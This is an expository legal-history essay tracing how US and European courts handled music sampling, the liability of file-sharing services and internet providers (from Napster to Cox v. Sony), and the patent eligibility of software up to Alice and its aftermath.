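The music business had largely worked out how to handle sampling by about 1993, but American courts still disagree about what the law requires. A sampler stores a short stretch of recorded sound as digital data and plays it back when a musician presses a key or pad. The musician can change the sound's pitch or speed, trim it, or repeat it as a loop. The most important American ruling on sampling arose from a rap song whose producer took two seconds of guitar from a funk record, lowered the pitch and looped the sound over 16 beats, about seven seconds.

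The first samplers, sold at the end of the 1970s, cost tens of thousands of dollars. In 1987 the American company E-mu released the SP-1200 for about $3,000, and within two years Public Enemy and De La Soul had made successful albums largely from pieces of other people's records. 1987 is therefore a reasonable date for mass adoption, though it is inferred from the equipment and the albums, while the dates for photocopiers and video recorders are based on counts of machines.

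A record usually carries two copyrights. One covers the song, its notes and words, and normally belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the recording, the sounds the musicians made, and normally belongs to a record label. A sample copies the recording and often part of the song, so a careful producer gets a licence for each. A producer who hires a guitarist to replay the same riff needs only a licence for the song, because the copyright in a recording does not cover imitations.

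### A trial ruling that changed the business

In July 1991 a lawyer for the rapper Biz Markie wrote to the brother of the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan, asking to use part of O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)". The brother gave no encouragement. According to the music critic Christgau, the record company released the album anyway because it assumed he was feigning reluctance. O'Sullivan sued on 13 November over a 20-second sample, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Songwriter Wins Large Settlement in Rap Suit* (1992). Five weeks later a federal trial judge in Manhattan, Kevin Duffy, permanently barred sales of the album and referred the case to prosecutors. His opinion, the Southern District of New York's *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* (1991), opens with "Thou shalt not steal". The two sides settled out of court before the end of the year for what sources called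 a "substantial" payment.

The ruling carried little weight as precedent. It bound no other court, and when the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, took up sampling in 2005, it declined to rely on Duffy's decision. The appeals judges complained that he had not said which of the two copyrights he was discussing and had given no analysis. But they also wrote that his ruling had led to a significant increase in requests for licences. Two lawyers, Chestukhin and Milov, likewise write that free sampling was common practice before the case and that clearance, meaning getting a licence in advance, was a necessity after it. A 1993 law review article that the Sixth Circuit quoted reported that clearinghouses had begun to sell permissions at agreed rates, that record companies and most music publishers had adopted licensing policies, and that more and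 more artists routinely asked for clearance.

In later deals, some owners charged a flat fee for a licence and others wanted a share of the new song. The Beastie Boys paid the jazz flautist James Newton's label a one-time fee of $1,000 in 1992 to sample his recording "Choir". Bridgeport Music, a publisher that controlled much of the funk musician George Clinton's work, claimed 37% of a rap composition under a 1998 agreement that let the rapper use one of its songs.

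By the early 1990s, clearance was the normal practice for established companies, but many people went on sampling without asking. In May 2001 Bridgeport and three related companies filed a complaint with nearly 500 counts against about 800 defendants, which the trial judge split into 476 separate suits. The licence market had begun to form before Duffy's ruling, since Biz Markie's lawyer had asked for permission four months earlier. The evidence for the change in practice is descriptive rather than statistical. The Sixth Circuit judges wrote that precise figures were impossible because nobody records the samples that owners miss or ignore.

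Even so, the music business changed much faster than companies did over photocopying. Most companies declined the publishers' licence until an appeals court ruled against Texaco. This was probably because outsiders could not see what a company's staff photocopied, whereas anyone could buy a rap album and listen for samples. An order to withdraw an album also threatened all of its income, not just the price of a licence.

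### Newton and Bridgeport

The appeals courts took up sampling more than a decade after Duffy did, starting with the copyright in a composition. The Beastie Boys had licensed Newton's recording but not his composition, so he sued over the latter. The six-second sample contained three sung notes, C, D flat and C, over a C on the flute, and the group repeated it more than forty times. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the Beastie Boys in *Newton v. Diamond* in 2003 and reaffirmed the result in 2004.

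The court applied an old rule, known as *de minimis*, that copyright law ignores copying so trivial that the average audience would not recognise its source. Newton's claim concerned only the written song, so the judges had to disregard everything distinctive about his playing, and three notes were not enough for a listener to recognise his work as a composer. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2005.

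The next dispute, over the use of a recording, was *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films*, one of the 476 suits. It concerned the two seconds of guitar from Clinton and Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam". The sample appeared in five places in the rap song "100 Miles and Runnin'", which was on the soundtrack of a 1998 film. The trial judge dismissed the claim, finding that no reasonable juror, even one who knew Clinton's music, would recognise the source without being told. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2004 and issued a revised opinion in 2005. Cronin's *410 F. 3d 792 (6th Cir. 2005)* reprints the opinion with a critical comment.

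The Sixth Circuit held that the exception for trivial copying does not apply to recordings. "Get a license or do not sample", the judges wrote. They relied mainly on the Copyright Act, under which the owner of a recording cannot object to a new one that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", meaning an imitation that someone has played afresh. Congress had added the word "entirely" in 1976. The judges inferred that the owner can object to any new recording that is not entirely independent, including one with a two-second sample.

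The judges also gave practical reasons. A flat rule is easy to enforce, and nobody samples by accident, whereas a composer may reuse a half-remembered tune without knowing it. They expected the market to keep licences cheap, since nobody would pay more than it costs to replay the part in a studio. That last argument works for a guitar riff that a session musician can copy, but less well for hip-hop, where the producer may want the sound of one particular record. Cronin cites a *Harvard Law Review* note that made a similar point, that the new work in rap does not exist apart from the sounds used to make it.

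The ruling left open whether copying a single note could infringe, and it let the trial judge consider fair use when the case returned to him. The court also invited the record industry to go back to Congress if the judges had misread the statute.

For a while lawyers could treat the two decisions as a pair. *US Courts confirm simple rules for sampling*, a note by the British law firm Swan Turton, called them two "clear and concise rules", one for songs and one for recordings.

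### Madonna's horns

In a case about Madonna's 1990 song "Vogue", VMG Salsoul claimed that the producer Shep Pettibone had taken a horn chord from "Love Break", an early-1980s dance record it owned. Pettibone had recorded "Love Break" himself. The chord lasted 0.23 seconds, and he had allegedly changed its key, shortened it and covered it with other instruments. The horns appeared five or six times in each disputed version of "Vogue". VMG Salsoul's own expert first misidentified which horn sounds Pettibone had copied, and corrected himself only after hearing the separate studio tracks. The judges thought an average audience was unlikely to do better.

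In the Ninth Circuit's *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), two of the three judges held that the exception for trivial copying covers recordings as well as songs. They rejected the Sixth Circuit's reading of the statute as a logical mistake, because a statement that an owner's rights do not reach pure imitations does not imply that they reach everything else. They also cited a 1976 House committee report, according to which a person infringes by reproducing "all or any substantial portion" of the recorded sounds. They doubted that copying a recording was special because it was a "physical taking", since the exception applies to photographs, and people can paste a fragment of one photograph into another.

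Judge Silverman dissented. He compared sampling to theft, where it is no defence that the thief took only a little. He also pointed out that the Sixth Circuit's rule had governed the music industry in Nashville for eleven years without Congress intervening. The majority answered that Congress's silence about one appeals court's ruling proves almost nothing. The majority's reading of the statute is more convincing, and almost every trial court that was free to choose had already refused to follow the Sixth Circuit. Silverman's argument is stronger on practical grounds, because a judge can apply his rule without guessing what an average listener would notice.

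### Why the disagreement has lasted

The Ninth Circuit judges knew they were creating a circuit split and called it an "unusual step". The split has now lasted ten years. The law firm Cooley noted in December 2016 that the two circuits were the only federal appeals courts to have ruled directly on the question. *Tiny Takes, Big Consequences* (2025), a law review article, still treated the split as open, and Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* confirms that the Supreme Court had not resolved it by 2026.

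The Supreme Court has had little chance to settle the disagreement. Leff explains in *If a Sound Recording Is Copied and Nobody Hears It* that the deadline for asking the justices to review the decisions passed in both cases. They refused one petition, Newton's, but it concerned songs, on which the courts agree.

The licence market probably explains much of this. The Sixth Circuit judges observed that licensing a sample seemed cheaper than litigating over it, so few disputes reach an appeal. A label that sells a record nationwide also has good reason to follow the stricter rule everywhere, because an owner may be able to sue in Tennessee. That isn't always possible, and judges there dismissed 19 of the 476 suits because they lacked jurisdiction over the defendants. But if most companies buy licences under either rule, nobody has much reason to pay for a case to decide which rule applies.

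### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

A German case shows how long a sampling dispute can last when neither side gives up. In 1977 the electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall". Twenty years later the producer Moses Pelham and a colleague copied about two seconds of its rhythm and looped them under "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk's founders, Ralf Hütter and Florian Schneider, sued in 1999 and won in the Hamburg trial court in 2004. According to Klassen-Rock's *Metall auf Metall* (2026), the case went to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's top civil court, five times, to the Constitutional Court once and to the EU Court of Justice twice.

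The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the lower courts had given too little weight to artistic freedom. The Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court how European copyright law applied. The EU court answered in July 2019 with a rule similar to the Ninth Circuit's. A sample, however short, can infringe the rights of a record's producer unless the new artist has changed it so much that it cannot be recognised by ear. Listeners could recognise Kraftwerk's rhythm, so the exception did not help Pelham.

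Although EU law had allowed member states to adopt a copyright exception for caricature, parody and pastiche since 2001, Germany's took effect only on 7 June 2021. In April 2022 the Hamburg appeals court held that "Nur mir" had been a lawful pastiche since that date. Hütter appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what counts as a pastiche (Case C-590/23).

The CJEU answered on 14 April (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'*, 2026). A pastiche must call an existing work to mind, differ noticeably from it, and use some of its characteristic elements in a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with it. That dialogue can be a tribute, an open imitation of style, or a humorous or critical response, but hidden borrowing does not qualify. The artist need not have intended a pastiche, as long as someone who knows the original could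 recognise it as one.

On 3 September 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected Hütter's appeal. Pelham had won, but only for his use of the two-second sample from June 2021 onwards. According to Schwarzkopp (2026) in *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*, Hütter stressed that the courts had sided with Kraftwerk for the years from 2002 to 2021 and that Pelham still owes damages. Deutschlandfunk, the national broadcaster, also described the ruling as a partial win for Pelham in *BGH gibt im Sampling-Streit um Kraftwerk-Beat Produzent Moses Pelham teilweise Recht* (2026).

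This probably does not settle European law. Pelham's lawyer said the ruling gave musicians legal certainty. The German record industry's association replied that if moving a recognisable sample into another genre counts as a dialogue, it is now unclear which commercial samples need a licence. The two EU rulings leave a gap. An artist does not need permission if nobody can recognise the sample, or if people recognise it and hear a response to the original. Someone who uses a recognisable drum loop because it sounds good may still need permission, and courts will have to decide case by case which loops are a response.

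### Six years or at least thirty-nine

Counting from 1987, American practice settled in about six years, if 1993 is taken as the point when clearance had become routine and record companies could plan their costs. The doctrine is still unsettled after 39 years, so lawyers cannot yet state one rule for the whole country. Both appeals courts would treat a recognisable, unlicensed sample of a recording as infringement unless fair use excused it. They disagree only about samples that listeners would not notice.

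| Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1987 | 1991 (Grand Upright) | 2003 (Newton, songs); 2005 (Bridgeport, recordings) | Practice: about 1993 (routine clearance). Doctrine: none by 2026 (censored, at least 39 years) | None, since the doctrine never settled |

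## File sharing

The main legal fight over file sharing lasted six years, far less than the one over photocopying, but the Supreme Court changed part of the law again in 2026. Record labels sued the first file-sharing company within seven months, and later its successors, because the companies gave music away without licences. Sampling disputes, by contrast, seldom reach an appeals court because a licence usually costs less than a lawsuit.

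Shawn Fanning released Napster on 1 June 1999. The program let people copy music from each other's computers for free, as MP3 files, which are small enough to send over the internet. It had more than 25 million users by October 2000, according to a *Time* article quoted in Menell's *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship* (2025). A rival company's internal papers put the number at 32 million in one place and 50 million in another.

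A Napster user kept songs in a folder on a home computer. When the user logged on, the program sent the names of those files, but not the files themselves, to Napster's servers, which combined them into an index of the files available from everyone online. Another user could search by title or artist, and the server returned a list of matches. It then supplied the address of the computer that held the chosen file, and the file went directly from that computer to the other user's.

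Napster never held a copy of the music, so the labels had to rely on secondary liability. A&M Records and seventeen other companies filed suit on 6 December 1999. In July 2000 the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the plaintiffs' music. The appeals court suspended her order while it heard the case, and in February 2001 it upheld most of her reasoning.

In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit first considered whether Napster's users had infringed copyright. Up to 87% of the files available may have been under copyright. Napster argued that users were trying songs before buying them or downloading music they already owned on CD, much as television viewers could lawfully tape a programme to watch later. The court rejected the comparison because those viewers kept their tapes at home, while anyone who listed a song on Napster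 made it available to millions of strangers.

The judges held that an operator who learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it contributes to the infringement, but that an operator without such information is not liable merely because people can use its system to exchange copyrighted files. The labels' trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and the company could have shut out the people who supplied them. The labels would probably also succeed on vicarious liability, which does not require knowledge, because Napster could bar any user and its future income depended on attracting more users.

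This ruling concerned a temporary order and came before any trial. Patel issued a narrower order in March 2001. Napster could not comply with it and shut down in July, two years after its launch.

### Networks without an index

The ruling gave programmers a strong reason to build networks whose operators could not know what people were copying. Aimster, which worked through America Online's instant-messaging service, tried to do this by encrypting transfers so that the company could not read them, though its server still searched users' computers and matched requests with files.

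The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected that defence in June 2003. Judge Posner (2003) wrote in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* that "willful blindness is knowledge". Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted songs as examples of what to share, and its club let members copy the 40 most popular songs with one click for $4.95 a month. The company had an estimated 2 to 3 million users but produced no evidence that any had ever used the service lawfully.

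Posner also disagreed with the Ninth Circuit that knowing about specific infringing uses was enough to make a company liable. He argued that a court should estimate how much of the use was lawful and ask whether the company could have reduced the rest at a reasonable cost. As an analogy, he said that a shopkeeper who sells dresses to customers he knows to be prostitutes is not an accomplice, but the owner of a massage parlour that sells only sex is. Both appeals courts had ruled for the labels, but they had used different tests.

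Other companies removed the central index. Grokster's software turned some users' computers into "supernodes", which kept temporary lists of the files on nearby machines and passed searches to one another. In some versions of StreamCast's Morpheus, each computer forwarded searches to the computers connected to it. Neither company ran a server that handled searches, and neither could tell which songs people were copying. Users downloaded well over 100 million copies of the two companies' software and shared billions of files a month.

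Commentators disagree about how far the companies designed their software around the law. Menell quotes December 2003 guidance from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented StreamCast. The guidance advised developers to build in "plausible deniability", split functions among several companies and offer no customer support. Menell, who filed a brief on the labels' side, calls this advice cynical, but Grokster and StreamCast had already been in court for two years when it was published. In *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, Seltzer asks whether reacting to a court ruling in this way is an attempt to encourage infringement or just sensible risk management.

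At first the new design worked as a legal defence. Film studios, record labels and music publishers sued Grokster and StreamCast in October 2001. Grokster and StreamCast won in the trial court in April 2003 and in the Ninth Circuit in August 2004. A statistician hired by the plaintiffs found that nearly 90% of the files on Grokster's network were under copyright, about the same share as on Napster. But without an index, the two companies did not learn of particular infringements in time to stop them. The Congressional Research Service called this the first music case in which a court had shielded file-sharing companies.

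### Inducement

On 27 June 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled nine to none against Grokster and StreamCast. The Ninth Circuit had read the 1984 video recorder ruling as protecting any product with substantial lawful uses, unless the maker knew of specific infringements and failed to act. Justice Souter wrote in the Court's opinion that the 1984 rule only stops a court from presuming bad intent from the product itself, so it does not protect a company if other evidence shows that it wanted its customers to infringe. The Court did not decide how much lawful use a product needs to qualify for the rule's protection.

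In MGM v. Grokster (2005), Justice Souter took the inducement test from patent law and older copyright cases. A company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The plaintiff has to prove that aim from the company's statements or other active steps. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough, and neither is ordinary technical support.

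The evidence against the two companies was unusually strong. StreamCast had designed an advertisement that asked where Napster's users went when "the lights went off", and its chief technology officer had said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Grokster had set up its website to attract people who searched for Napster. Souter added that neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files and that both sold advertising, so they earned more as people copied more. He would not have inferred intent from either fact alone.

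Under the theory, liability depends more on a company's conduct than on its technology. If two companies distributed identical software, only the one that advertised it as a way to get free hit songs would be liable. This protects honest inventors, but it also rewards companies that are careful about what they write down.

The justices disagreed about whether the companies would be liable without such evidence. Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues thought a trial might show that the companies were also liable under the 1984 rule, while Justice Breyer and two others thought the software passed that rule's test. Souter's opinion did not resolve the question.

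The Court sent the case back to the trial judge without itself finding the companies liable. Grokster closed in November 2005 under a settlement. StreamCast continued to litigate, and the trial judge held that it had induced infringement.

### Suing the users

The labels also sued individuals. In September 2003, while Grokster was winning in court, their trade association organised suits against 261 people. Investigators joined the networks, noted the internet addresses of computers offering songs, and used court orders to get the customers' names from internet providers. The labels had sued tens of thousands of people by December 2008, when they announced they would stop bringing such cases. Most defendants settled for a few thousand dollars, and those settlements set no legal precedent.

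People had reason to pay because a copyright owner can claim $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss. Congress had raised these amounts in 1999. In 2006 the labels sued Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, over 24 songs shared on the Kazaa network. She refused to pay and went to trial.

| Decision | Damages | Per song |
|---|---|---|
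| First jury, October 2007 | $222,000 | $9,250 |
| Second jury, June 2009 | $1,920,000 | $80,000 |
| Trial judge's reduction, January 2010 | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| Third jury, November 2010 | $1,500,000 | $62,500 |
| Trial judge's reduction, July 2011 | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| Eighth Circuit, September 2012 | $222,000 | $9,250 |

The judge ordered the second trial because he decided he had been wrong to tell the first jury that putting a song in a shared folder counted as distributing it, even if nobody copied it. The labels rejected his first reduction of the damages, which led to the third trial. The Eighth Circuit, the regional appeals court, restored the original award but did not decide whether putting a song in a shared folder counted as distribution. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013.

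So a person who shared music could learn quite early that it was illegal, but not how much they would have to pay. Three juries set damages for the same 24 songs, which would have cost less than $24 in Apple's iTunes store. The largest award was almost nine times the smallest.

### The market moves on

Apple opened that store on 28 April 2003, three days after Grokster's first win, and sold songs for 99 cents each. Subscription services such as Spotify, which reached the United States in 2011, later offered a large catalogue for a monthly fee. Once listeners could easily get almost any song legally, they had less reason to copy it, and the labels had less to gain from suing them.

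It is less certain how much money the labels lost to file sharing. Record sales fell by about 30% after Napster appeared. In 2004 two economists, Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf, attributed the fall to other causes. They looked at American album sales during German school holidays, when German teenagers had more time to be online and so offered more files for Americans to copy. The holidays should not otherwise affect American sales, so a drop would have pointed to file sharing, but they found no such effect. Another economist, Stan Liebowitz, asked for their data to check the result, and they refused. Menell reports that most other studies found that file sharing had reduced sales, as one would expect when people can get a good copy free.

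American recorded music is now a $17.7 billion industry, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). That is more than the roughly $14.6 billion it earned in 1999, but less when adjusted for inflation. Menell argues that licensed services could survive only if the courts curbed piracy. This is plausible, but such services could start without a legal victory, since iTunes opened when the labels were losing in court.

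### Cox v. Sony

To stop the remaining copying, the labels turned to the companies that sell internet access. In 2013 and 2014 they sent Cox Communications, a large American provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing songs with BitTorrent, a system in which users exchange pieces of a file. Cox warned customers up to a dozen times before it considered cutting them off. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), Cox disconnected 32 people for repeated infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

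Sony Music and other companies sued Cox, an internet provider, in 2018. Cox could not use the 1998 safe harbour for online services because an appeals court had already found that it had no reasonable policy for removing repeat infringers. In 2019 a Virginia jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, cancelled the award and ordered a new trial on damages. It rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged the same monthly fee whatever its customers did online, so it did not profit directly from the infringement. But the court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

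The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. All nine justices sided with Cox, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as Grokster and StreamCast had, or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged infringement, though only weakly.

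Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement, and that Congress normally states such liability when it wants to impose it. He was therefore unwilling to extend that liability beyond what the Court had already recognised.

The decision displaced a rule that federal appeals courts had followed since 1971, under which someone who knows about an infringement and "materially contributes" to it is liable. The Ninth Circuit used this test against Napster, and the Fifth Circuit used a version of it against another internet provider, Grande, in 2024. Souter had cited the 1971 case with apparent approval in 2005, and had written that the 1984 ruling left room for other theories of fault. For twenty-one years after Grokster, lawyers had advised clients that inducement and knowing assistance were separate grounds for liability. Thomas eliminated the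 second ground without discussing the appeals court decisions that had created it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but for a narrower reason. Cox knew that someone using a particular connection had infringed, but it could not tell which member of a household was responsible, or whether a neighbour had borrowed the Wi-Fi password, so it could not have intended to help that person. But she would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a company can be liable for knowingly and deliberately helping a wrongdoer. She objected that the majority had limited liability "without any meaningful explanation" and had made the 1998 safe harbour obsolete, because internet providers no longer faced a realistic risk of liability. Thomas replied that the safe harbour is only a defence and creates no duty to disconnect anyone.

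Sotomayor has the better reading of the earlier cases. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) warn critics against losing sight of the larger picture, but even they write that the majority mischaracterised precedent. Ochoa adds that the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony could do nothing about a video recorder once it had sold it, but an internet provider deals with its customers every month and can cut them off. The record industry had made the same argument against Aimster in 2003, and Posner had partly accepted it. The advantage of Thomas's rule is that judges can apply it easily.

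The ruling soon affected other cases, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the Grande decision and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) predicted that the ruling would affect a similar suit seeking up to $2.6 billion from Verizon. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that Congress could write its own standard into the Copyright Act, though Ochoa doubts that the rival industries would agree on one. Vicarious liability remains available, so Napster would probably still lose today, but not for failing to remove files it knew about.

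### Why 2005 is the settling date

The main dispute was whether companies that built file-sharing services were responsible for what people copied with them. The Supreme Court settled it in 2005, and Cox left the inducement rule in place. The lag is six years counting from 1999, or five counting from 2000, when Napster had tens of millions of users, so the choice of start date matters much less here than it did for video recorders.

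Cox fits better as a reopening of the dispute than as its end, because the Court overturned a rule on which lawyers had long relied. That rule, about knowing assistance, had looked secure for decades until the labels won their verdict against Cox in 2019. Someone could argue instead that the dispute was over everyone who helps the files to move, including internet providers, and that it lasted until 2026, which would make the lag 27 years.

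| Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1999 (A&M v. Napster) | 2001 (Ninth Circuit, Napster) | 2005 (Grokster) | 2026 (Cox v. Sony) |

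## Software patents

The law on software patents has reversed direction twice, while the rule on file sharing changed once after lawyers had come to rely on it. The Supreme Court rejected two software patent applications in the 1970s. Courts then allowed more patents until, by 1998, almost anything useful qualified. Since 2010, Supreme Court decisions have again ruled out many software patents.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. The owner defines the invention in numbered sentences called claims. Section 101 of the US patent statute allows a patent on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". For more than 170 years, the Supreme Court has also recognised three exceptions that the statute does not mention: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas (Datzov and Rantanen, *Predictable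 Unpredictability*, 2025). The exceptions are meant to prevent anyone from owning a basic idea and blocking everything that others might build on it.

Whether software can be patented at all is a question of eligibility, which is separate from whether an invention is new or obvious. Software is hard to classify because a program runs on a physical machine but often consists of calculations that a person could do with a pencil. The smartphone patent suits and the copyright case *Google v. Oracle* were mostly about other questions.

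The lag starts in 1969, when IBM, then the dominant computer maker, announced that it would charge for software separately from its machines. This is the least certain start date so far. Independent firms were already selling packaged programs in the mid-1960s, and Martin Goetz of Applied Data Research received a patent on a sorting method in 1968. But most households bought no software until personal computers spread in the 1980s. Counting from 1981, when IBM released its own personal computer, would shorten the lag by twelve years.

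### Numbers, alarms and rubber

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), two Bell Labs inventors sought to patent a method for converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to ordinary binary. Binary-coded decimal gives each digit its own four bits, so 53 is 0101 0011, while in ordinary binary it is 110101. The patent office rejected the claims, but an appeals court ruled for the inventors in 1971. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Douglas reasoned that the method had no substantial practical use except on a computer, so a patent would in effect cover the mathematics itself. He denied that the decision barred patents on all programs and suggested that Congress look into the matter.

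Dale Flook's claim was narrower. In an oil refinery, an alarm sounds when a reading such as temperature passes a limit, and the right limit shifts while the plant is starting up. Flook used a formula to keep recalculating it. Other people could still have used the formula outside refining, but the Court rejected the claim by six votes to three in *Parker v. Flook* (1978). Justice Stevens treated the formula as if it were already known and found nothing inventive in the rest of the claim, because refineries already monitored readings and adjusted alarms by computer.

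*Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) concerned a method of curing rubber in a heated mould. Manufacturers could not measure the temperature inside the press accurately, so they often cured the rubber for too long or not long enough. James Diehr and Theodore Lutton measured the temperature constantly and had a computer recalculate the curing time with a well-known equation and open the press at the right moment. They won by five votes to four. Justice Rehnquist wrote that judges must consider a claim as a whole, including its old parts.

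The reasoning in *Diehr* is hard to reconcile with *Flook*, and Stevens dissented. The results are easier to reconcile, because Flook's method ended with a new number and Diehr's with properly cured rubber, but many programs fall between those two cases.

### The years when nearly everything qualified

Congress created the Federal Circuit, the patent appeals court, in 1982, and the Supreme Court then largely left software patents alone. *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998) concerned Signature's patent on a computer system for mutual funds that pooled their money in one portfolio to save costs. The system calculated each fund's share of the pool every day. The Federal Circuit held the system eligible for a patent because it produced "a useful, concrete and tangible result", even though that result was only a share price. It also rejected the old belief that business methods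 could not be patented.

Lemley and Zyontz write in *Does Alice Target Patent Trolls?* (2021) that the decision effectively removed eligibility limits for a decade, and that litigation over them fell almost to zero. A lawyer in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that the law had taken 29 years to settle.

The next inventors, Bernard Bilski and Rand Warsaw, tried to patent a way to protect buyers and sellers of a commodity such as coal from changes in its price. An intermediary sells to users at one fixed price and buys from producers at another, so that the two risks cancel out. In 2008 the Federal Circuit used their case to replace the *State Street* test with one that required a process to use a particular machine or turn a physical thing into something different. In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), all nine justices agreed that the claims covered an abstract idea, but they said that the Federal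 Circuit's test was only a useful clue and offered no other test. Four of them would have excluded business methods from patents altogether.

### Alice's escrow method in two steps

The replacement came in 2012 in *Mayo v. Prometheus*, a case about drug doses, and the Court applied it to software two years later in a dispute between Alice Corporation and CLS Bank. Alice owned patents on a computerised way to reduce settlement risk, the risk that only one side of a trade will pay. CLS Bank, which settles currency trades, sued to have the patents declared invalid, and Alice countersued for infringement. The Federal Circuit's judges heard the case together in 2013 and were so divided that no part of any opinion had a majority or set a precedent, as the law firm Venable (2014) pointed out.

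Suppose one company owes another dollars and is owed yen in return. If it pays first and the other goes bankrupt, it loses its money. Under Alice's method, an intermediary keeps a "shadow" record of each company's bank accounts and fills in the real balances at the start of the day. It adjusts the records after each trade and allows only trades the companies can cover. At the end of the day it instructs the banks to carry out the permitted trades, which nobody can then cancel.

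Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014). The first step of the Court's test for patent eligibility is to decide whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. Without the computer, Alice's method is a trusted third party checking that both sides of a transaction can pay before either does. Thomas held that this was a long-standing commercial practice, like hedging in *Bilski*, and therefore abstract. He declined to define "abstract idea" any further.

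Step two is to look for an "inventive concept", something that makes the claim significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. Thomas first considered the parts separately. Keeping shadow records is electronic bookkeeping, and computers routinely fetch balances, update them and send instructions. Together, he found, the parts only carried out the same idea on an ordinary computer. The method did not improve the computer or any other technology, whereas Diehr's method had improved the curing of rubber. Alice's claims to a computer system and a disk holding the program failed too, since otherwise a skilled drafter could escape the rule by describing any method as a machine.

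### Measured effects

Datzov and Rantanen collected all 386 of the Federal Circuit's eligibility decisions from March 2012 to December 2023, including those in which the court gave no reasons. Before *Alice* there were too few cases to give a meaningful rate of invalidation. The court decided five in 2013 and 57 in 2017. From 2014 onwards, the court ruled against the patent owner or applicant about nine times in ten. The lowest yearly rate was 75.5%, in 2020.

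Patent owners did better in the lower courts. Lemley and Zyontz combined 808 trial and appeal decisions from July 2014 to June 2019 and found that 63.1% invalidated at least one patent. Software accounted for about 90% of the decisions. Courts upheld a patent, at least for the time being, in 40.3% of the software decisions and 56.6% of the biotechnology and life sciences decisions. Owners nearly always lost in the first months after *Alice*, but the results were close to even by 2018 and 2019.

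The appeal figures look harsher partly because of procedure. When a trial judge throws out a patent, the case ends and the owner can appeal at once, but when a judge refuses to do so, the case usually continues. In *Berkheimer v. HP* (2018), the Federal Circuit made early dismissal harder by holding that whether a feature is conventional can be a question of fact. Neither study shows how a typical software patent would fare, because both leave out disputes that settled before a ruling.

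*Adjusting to Alice*, a study by the US patent office's economists, is the main evidence on applications. It used court cases to identify the technologies affected by the *Alice* ruling and compared them with others. In the 18 months after the ruling, the chance that an examiner's first response would reject an application as ineligible rose by 31%. According to IPWatchdog (2020), a patent news site, it then fell by 25% in the year after the office issued new guidance in January 2019. If the rate did not change between those two periods, the rise and fall would almost cancel out.

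The US patent office kept granting software patents after *Alice*. IPWatchdog's *Software-Related U.S. Patent Grants in 2022 Remained Steady* (2023) puts the software-related share of new US patents at 63.1% in 2021 and 63.5% in 2022, and its *U.S., EPO and Chinese Software-Related Patent Grants Remained Steady in 2023* (2024) reports little change in 2023. These counts use a very broad definition, including every patent in technical classes likely to involve software, and they start too late to compare with the years before *Alice*.

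By a narrower measure, the share of patents with claims to "non-transitory" storage holding a program rose from almost nothing to nearly 22% in 15 years (Crouch, 2024, *The Rise of 'Non-Transitory' Claims*). The rise is weak evidence of growth in software patenting, because lawyers adopted the phrase to get around a rule against patenting signals.

### The patent office and the courts diverge

In its 2019 guidance, the US patent office told examiners to treat only three kinds of subject matter as abstract: mathematics, mental processes and certain ways of organising human activity. A claim involving one of these could still be eligible if it put the abstract idea to practical use. In Lemley and Zyontz's view, this effectively told examiners to ignore Federal Circuit decisions. The Federal Circuit said that year that it respected the office's expertise but was not bound by its guidance.

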